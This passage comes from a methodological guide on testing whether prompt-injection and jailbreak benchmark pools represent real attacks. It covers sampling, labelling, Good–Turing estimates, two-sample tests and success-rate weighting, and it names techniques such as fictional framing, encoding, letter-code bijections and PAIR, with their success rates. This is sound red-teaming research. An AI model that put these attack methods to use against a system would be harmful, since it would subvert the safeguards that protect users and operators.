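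Less familiar techniques succeeded in some scenarios where the fixed template had failed. A fictional framing worked in one, and the French instruction to the travel assistant worked in another. None of the rival attackers succeeded with either technique. But AUTOPI can try up to 132 narrow techniques in a scenario, so some of these extra successes may come from having more attempts. Of the 132 techniques, 54 never appeared in a successful attack, but AUTOPI stops at its first success in each scenario, so it may not have tested all of them fairly.

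## How can a benchmark designer test whether a test set is representative?

A test set is representative if its mix of attacks matches a stated population, so a designer needs evidence about both. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the population of attacks that the test set should represent.
2. Collect a reference sample, a set of attacks gathered independently of the benchmark to stand for that population.
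3. Label the goal and the technique of every attack separately, and measure how well the labellers agree.
4. Compare the mix in the test set with the mix in the reference sample, and estimate what the reference sample missed.
5. Test on families held out of the test set and on attacks that appeared after its completion.
6. Report the gaps next to the scores.

### Name the population

The description of the attacks that the test set should represent needs to cover the kind of system, the attacker, the attack route and the time period. It should also state whether it counts attempts or attackers. If one visitor to a library's website makes 300 attempts to fool the assistant and 30 others make one each, that visitor accounts for 91% of the attempts but 3% of the attackers.

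For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers only known jailbreaks sent as a single text prompt, and it specifies that the attacker can't see the system prompt or the model's internals.

Whether a pool looks representative can depend on the population it is compared with. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 real incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Obfuscation appears in one of them (8%), compared with 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition attacks. Structural spoofing appears in five (38%), compared with 35% and 76%. For both techniques, the benchmark rates are close to the incident rates but far below the competition rates. Thirteen incidents is a very small sample, and most of them involve systems connected to tools, while the competition attackers were trying to get past several defences. The competition is probably the more useful comparison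 for a company that puts a filter in front of its assistant.

The purpose of the test matters too. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, suggest aiming for closeness to real user prompts when a company wants to know how often its product will misbehave in use, and for breadth when it wants to discover risks. To measure closeness, they tune a small language model on real user prompts and calculate its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text:

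fidelity = perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts

A fidelity near 1 means the generated prompts are about as predictable as real ones. But a thousand copies of one natural-sounding attack could also score 1, so measuring fidelity can't replace comparing the mixes of attacks.

### Collect a reference sample

No convenient source is a random sample of attacks. The library's logs contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, a public contest attracts people who like puzzles, and hired red teamers tend to use methods they already know. Randomly sampling the open web is impractical for most designers because injections are so rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan that found about 12,000 at 1.2 billion web addresses, or one per 100,000.

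The best option is usually to combine sources with different biases after comparing the mix of attacks in each. If encoded attacks make up 4%, 5% and 6% of three sources, 5% is a reasonable estimate. If they make up 1%, 5% and 40%, an average would hide that the true share is unknown.

The sources must also be independent of one another and of the test set. Two datasets copied from the same forum count as one source. Repetition within a source can also distort the mix. Damianakis and Psounis analysed the competition separately from the benchmarks because its many near-duplicate templates would have dominated any count. A designer who uses the reference sample to choose attacks for the pool can't then use the same sample to show that the pool matches. One solution is to split the sample at random, build the pool with one half and test it with the other.

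### Label goals and techniques separately

MLCommons treats the harmful outcome and the attack mechanism as separate axes, because any mechanism can serve any outcome. With a single combined label, such as "role-play about crime", a designer couldn't tell whether a pool lacks role-play or lacks requests about crime. Labellers also shouldn't know which set an attack came from, or they may find more variety in the new attacks because they expect to.

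Overall agreement between labellers can be high even when they disagree about the families that matter. Suppose two people label 200 attacks and each marks ten as encoded, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 190 attacks, or 95%, but on only five of the 15 that either of them marked as encoded. Benchmark designers should therefore report agreement for each family.

Small error rates also matter more for rare families. If 10 of 1,000 attacks are encoded, and a labeller finds nine of them but wrongly labels 1% of the others as encoded, the reported total is about 19, almost twice the true number. Such errors are realistic. For *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis compared single labelling runs by a language model with a reference set in which one of the two researchers had settled the disputed labels. About 11% of the narrow technique labels the model assigned were wrong, and it missed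 13% of the techniques present.

Written rules settle many disagreements about labels. Chang and colleagues tested four language models as labellers on 1,049 cases that people had already labelled. Much of the variation between models concerned questions such as whether an attack was on the user's topic. The researchers had to decide that booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, although both are travel. Another designer could reasonably decide the opposite and get a different mix of labels from the same attacks.

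### Compare the mixes

A simple measure of the difference between two mixes is half the sum of the differences in family share:

difference in mix = ½ × Σ |share in test set − share in population|

The total difference is the share of the test set that would have to change family to match the population. The library's logs contain 80% false authority attacks, 15% fiction and 5% encoding, while its test pool is split equally among the three. The total difference is ½ × (46.7 + 18.3 + 28.3), or about 47%. For the pool of 16 authority attacks and 4 fiction attacks, it is only 5%, although that pool has no encoded attacks. The designer should therefore list the missing families as well as the total difference.

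The reference sample also has sampling error. If a family makes up 5% of a random sample of 200 attacks, that estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a pool with 7% of its attacks from that family may still match the population.

### Estimate what the reference sample missed

A reference sample can also miss a family entirely. If a family makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n attacks misses it with probability

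(1 − p)ⁿ

A family that makes up 1% of attacks is missing from 37% of random samples of 100 and 5% of samples of 300. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) approximates the chance that a sample of n attacks misses a given one of K equally common families as e^(−n/K). A sample with as many attacks as there are families therefore misses about 37% of them on average.

The designer doesn't know p for a family that nobody has seen, but the families seen exactly once give a clue. The Good–Turing estimate is

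share of the population in unseen families ≈ number of families seen once / n

If 12 of 200 attacks belong to families that appear only once in the sample, the estimated chance that the next attack comes from an unseen family is 12 / 200, or 6%. This is because an attack removed at random from the sample, and treated as the next to arrive, has a 12 in 200 chance of belonging to a family absent from the other 199.

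*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples. It also cites an earlier result by Robbins that bounds the average squared error by 1/n. For 200 attacks, the typical error could be up to 7 percentage points, so 6% is a rough figure. For 2,000 attacks, the limit is about 2 points.

The 6% is a share of attacks, not a number of families. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes other estimators for the number. The Chao estimator also uses the families seen twice. If there are five of these, it puts the number of unseen families at 12² / (2 × 5), or about 14. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many of them a larger sample would reveal:

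expected new families = t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Here fₖ is the number of families seen k times, and t is the number of additional attacks divided by the original number. If f₁ = 12, f₂ = 5, f₃ = 3 and f₄ = 1, another 100 attacks (t = 0.5) should reveal about five new families. The prediction becomes unreliable when there are more additional attacks than original ones, because the later terms can then become huge.

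All of these estimates depend on how attacks are labelled. If a labeller files a new kind of attack under an existing family, it never counts as a family seen once. A finer list of families usually produces more families seen once, and so a higher estimate.

### Adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each attack is an independent draw from the same population. Software testers have used it for fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. In one example from *STADS* (2018), the estimated chance that the next input would reach something new fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

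Many fuzzers, however, adapt by keeping inputs that reached new parts of the program and building on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for searches without adaptation substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. A tester who relied on them might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

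An adaptive attacker causes the same problem. It returns to techniques that have worked, so it uses a few families many times and few families only once. The estimate then falls even if many other families would work. For example, the version of AUTOPI that only rewrites a strong template had used 20 techniques in its successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B by the hundredth attempt per scenario, and it found no others in the next 500. The search looked complete, but when Damianakis and Psounis also counted the full version's successes, the total rose to 32.

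One remedy is to draw one attack at random from each of many independent attackers and apply the estimate to those attacks. The attackers can adapt freely, because each contributes only one attack. The result describes what such attackers tend to use, which may still leave out techniques that none of them thought of.

### Compare technique coverage at equal size

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the share of a taxonomy's techniques that produce at least one successful injection for a given attacker, target and benchmark. Because the definition requires success, coverage depends on the target. The full version of AUTOPI covered 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, a far more robust model that they tested on fewer scenarios. A designer describing a pool should therefore report which techniques it contains and, separately,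 which of them succeed against each model.

Coverage also grows with the number of attacks. If one family makes up 91% of a population of attacks and nine others make up 1% each, a random sample of 50 contains 4.6 of the ten families on average, and a sample of 300 contains 9.6. A designer who compared the two samples directly might conclude that the second came from a more varied source.

The solution is to draw random subsets of equal size from each set and average the results. If a set has N successful attacks and N_f of them use technique f, the expected number of techniques in a subset of k is

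Σ_f [1 − C(N − N_f, k) / C(N, k)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Each term is the chance that the subset includes technique f at least once.

Subset size can change how attackers rank. On AgentDojo, the attacker PIMiner used more techniques than AUTOPI in subsets of eight successful attacks (14.3 against 10.1), but AUTOPI used more in subsets of 60 or more. Each PIMiner attack combines more techniques, while AUTOPI keeps adding rarer ones as the subset grows. A designer should therefore report coverage at a range of subset sizes. Hu and colleagues instead fix the number of attempts, and count a combination of policy and language as covered if an attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts for it in 10,000 attempts.

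Damianakis and Psounis also report the average difference between the technique sets of two successful attacks, which doesn't grow with the number of attacks. It is 0 if all attacks use the same techniques and 1 if no two share any. On AgentDojo, it was 0.75 for AUTOPI, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for CtH. This measure favours AUTOPI, because its attacks use fewer techniques and so have fewer chances to share one.

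### Check beyond the taxonomy

Scoring AUTOPI by the same list that guides it favours it over its rivals. Coverage could also reach 100% while an attack family is missing, because the generator won't search for a family that isn't on the list and the score won't count it.

Chang and colleagues' generator has a similar weakness. They checked their 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases with their own automatic labeller, which accepted 35 on the first try and the other five within three. The high acceptance rate shows that the generator and the labeller apply the definitions in much the same way, but both could make the same mistakes.

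Besides their embedding check, Damianakis and Psounis gave the labellers only the text of each attack, not the technique that AUTOPI had intended. The rival attackers provided another check, because they succeeded with three techniques that never worked for the full version of AUTOPI: splitting an instruction into parts, rewording it and appealing to emotion. But all the labels came from one taxonomy, and Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AUTOPI with another.

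A designer could also ask people who have never seen the taxonomy to sort a mix of generated and reference attacks by how they work. If one of their groups contains many reference attacks and almost no generated ones, the generator has probably missed that type of attack. This works even if the taxonomy has no name for the group.

### Test whether two sets differ

Statistical two-sample tests ask whether two sets could have come from the same population. They can run on embeddings, without labels.

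A kernel test uses a function, the kernel, that gives the similarity of two texts. It then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within set X + average similarity within set Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

With the plain dot product as the kernel, MMD² is the sum of the mean similarities within each set minus twice the mean similarity between the sets. Jain and colleagues found that the new attacks had a mean similarity of 0.21 to one another and 0.14 to b3. If the b3 attacks had a mean similarity of 0.18 to one another, MMD² would be about 0.21 + 0.18 − 0.28, or 0.11, excluding each text's similarity to itself. This version compares only the average embeddings. With kernels that *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) calls characteristic, MMD is zero only if the two populations are identical.

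To test whether a difference between two sets is larger than chance would produce, researchers mix the sets, split them again at random and recalculate the difference, often 1,000 times. *CondRelBench* (2026), a language benchmark, used such a test to compare texts from medical papers, texts from Reddit and synthetic texts. All three pairs differed, each with a corrected p-value of 0.002997. This is 3/1,001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles and a correction for three comparisons, so it seems that no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one. These p-values are strong evidence that the sets differ, but they don't show how much or in what way.

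In a classifier test, researchers label each text by the set it came from, train a classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains that if the sets come from the same population, the classifier's accuracy should stay near chance. With 200 test texts, half from each set, an accuracy above about 56% would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. The designer can also look at the texts classified correctly with the most confidence to learn how the sets differ.

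For attack pools, both tests will almost always find a difference, as Fomin's dataset classifier did, but the difference may only be in topic. If "expense claim" appears in only one set, a classifier can use that phrase alone to tell the sets apart.

The designer can measure how much topic contributes by training the same classifier on the goals alone. If it reaches 94% on the full attacks and 92% on the goals, there is little sign of a difference in technique. A better test compares only attacks with the same goal. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a company is serving the model it advertises, similarly compares two responses only if they answer the same prompt. A designer could use a kernel that counts only pairs of attacks with the same goal, give both sets the same mix of goals, and shuffle attacks only within each goal. Differences in length, format and authorship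 would remain, so people would still need to read the attacks.

A test that finds no difference between two sets of attacks doesn't prove that they match, since a small sample can miss a large difference. To claim a match, a designer needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the sets differ by at least a chosen margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. If an attack family makes up 30% of both populations, the designer would need at least about 450 attacks in each set to show that the family's shares differ by less than 5 percentage points.

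### Hold out families and wait for later attacks

A matching mix is useful only if the score on the test set predicts how the model performs on other attacks. The designer can check this by removing one family at a time and seeing whether results on the remaining families predict the model's ASR on the removed one. For example, the library assistant's good results on authority and fiction attacks would not have predicted its weakness to encoded ones, so the designer should be wary of assuming that they predict results for other families missing from the test set.

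Later attacks provide a harder test, because the designer couldn't have chosen the pool to fit them. The designer freezes the pool, collects attacks that appear over the next few months, and runs both sets on the same version of the model. The designer then checks how many later attacks belong to families missing from the pool, and whether attack success rates differ between the two sets within the families they share. If 8 of 100 later attacks belong to new families, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%.

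The comparison should include several defences, because an old attack pool may no longer show differences between them. Chang and colleagues also ran their 40 original and 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases with each of four defences, and on a model trained to resist injections. None of the original attacks succeeded in any of the six setups, including the undefended model, so they couldn't show which defences worked better. Of the rewritten attacks, seven succeeded against the undefended model, eight with MELON, which looks for injections by rerunning the agent with the user's task masked, and one with CaMeL, which keeps planning separate from untrusted data. Forty cases are too few to distinguish seven successes from eight.

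### Weight the success rate by family

When a pool contains every important family but in the wrong proportions, the designer can correct the score without changing the pool. As a share of attempts,

ASR = Σ_f (share of family f in the population × ASR on family f)

For example, suppose a pool contains only attacks from family A, and their ASR is 1%. If real attacks are 90% family A and 10% family B, and family B succeeds 60% of the time, the true ASR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. Weighting would have given the right answer if the pool had contained some attacks from family B, but without any, the designer has no success rate to multiply by the 10%.

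The Good–Turing estimate can bound this uncertainty. If unseen families make up an estimated 6% of attacks and the weighted ASR on known families is 10%, the overall ASR lies between 9.4% (if no attack from an unseen family succeeds) and 15.4% (if they all do).

The weights must add up to 100%, so each attack can belong to only one group. This is a problem for taxonomies that allow several labels per attack. In the competition sample that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the shares of the six classes add up to 327%. The designer can instead treat each combination of classes as a group. Six classes allow 63 combinations, but most are rare, since 77% of the benchmark templates use only one or two classes.

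Weighting also magnifies errors in small groups. If a family makes up half of the population but has only five attacks in the pool, an ASR of around 50% on those five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. After weighting, this adds 11 points to the error of the total. Damianakis and Psounis recommend including several distinct templates for every class and adding more obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion than existing benchmarks have. Such a pool may be unrepresentative by design, but it gives a usable ASR for each class, and the weights can correct the total.

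### Report each attack's variants

Even within one family, the ASR can depend on settings that a benchmark never mentions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report every variant they tested, along with two summaries:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = requests on which at least one variant succeeds / all requests

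One study tested PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack after seeing the target's response. The study combined three templates with three settings for the number of rounds, and ran the resulting nine variants on 100 harmful requests against Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 69% of the requests and the average variant on 39.7%. The variant sensitivity, which is the difference between these rates divided by the best rate, was therefore 0.425. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the nine variants succeeded. A pool that contained only the best variant would exaggerate the attack's typical success and still miss 19 requests on which another variant worked.

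With one round, the three templates tested by Maple and colleagues succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests, but some of the gain may come from trying more often. If each attempt succeeded at random, with the same chance for every request, three attempts with the best template alone would reach 56%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run one template three times and compare the result with the combined result of three different templates.

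Their second example shows how much the results depend on the choice of variants. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the model a letter code through examples and then sends a request in that code. Across 36 variants on Mistral-7B, the best ASR was 81%, the mean was 15.9%, the union coverage was 100% and the variant sensitivity was 0.80. But the best variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so its request was not encoded. The six variants without a code had a mean ASR of 65.7% and a variant sensitivity of only 0.19. A designer who included the best variant as an example of encoding would have a successful attack that doesn't test encoding. Labellers should therefore classify each attack by the text the target receives, not by the method's name.

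### Renew the pool without losing comparisons

Attack pools become less useful as attacks leak and models change. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to rebuild a pool with little human work. They run existing attack methods against four small development models to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into a large set of candidate attacks. A selection rule then picks 500 for the benchmark. The researchers can add new models or attack methods as they appear and run the process again.

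The selection rule affects what the pool represents. The table shows three versions of the single-turn benchmark, tested on ten models that were not used to build it. The ASR is the share of attacks that succeed, averaged over the models. The last column shows the number of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for ASR do not overlap.

| Selection rule | Average ASR | Goals included | Pairs of models separated |
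|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 39 of 45 |
| Most successful attacks overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 32 of 45 |
| Best attacks for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 38 of 45 |

Choosing the most successful attacks produced the highest attack success rate but dropped more than a fifth of the goals and separated the fewest models. Zhang and colleagues define "coverage" as the share of goals included, so a selection can have 100% coverage even if it removed whole families of techniques. A designer who reruns the process should label the techniques in each new version.

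Scores are comparable within one version of a benchmark, where every model faces the same attacks, but not across versions. If model A had an attack success rate of 20% on last year's pool and model B has 30% on this year's, B may be weaker or the new pool may be harder. If A's rate on the new pool is 35%, B is more robust than A against those attacks. Designers should run a few older models on every new version. Models with published weights are the safest choice because no company can withdraw them.

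MLCommons compares each model's responses with and without an attack. This adjusts for a change in the underlying requests, but a new set of attacks can still be harder than the old one. Designers can also keep some old attacks in each new version to link it to earlier ones, though developers will have had longer to train on those attacks.

### Report the gaps

The report on a benchmark should list the families and combinations it contains, with the number of attacks and the ASR for each. Chang and colleagues would also list deliberate exclusions and any properties that can't be determined from the available information. For AgentDojo, they couldn't determine whether the system trusts the source of an attack. Leaving that entry blank is more useful than guessing, because a reader whose assistant trusts internal email can then see that the benchmark may not apply.

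The evidence a designer needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The pool already contains these attacks | Nearest-neighbour search with a calibrated threshold |
| The pool covers the families on a list | Technique labels, with agreement reported for each family |
| Few attacks belong to unknown families | Good–Turing estimate on independent draws |
| One generator finds more techniques than another | Coverage on the same target at equal sizes, plus a check outside the taxonomy |
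| The pool matches the population | Family shares compared with an independent reference sample, within a margin chosen in advance |
| Two sets differ in technique | Two-sample test on attacks with the same goals, followed by reading |
| The score estimates the success rate in use | ASR weighted by family, with limits for unseen families |
| The score will hold for future attacks | Attacks collected after the pool was frozen |
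| A new model is more robust than an old one | Both models tested on the same version of the pool |
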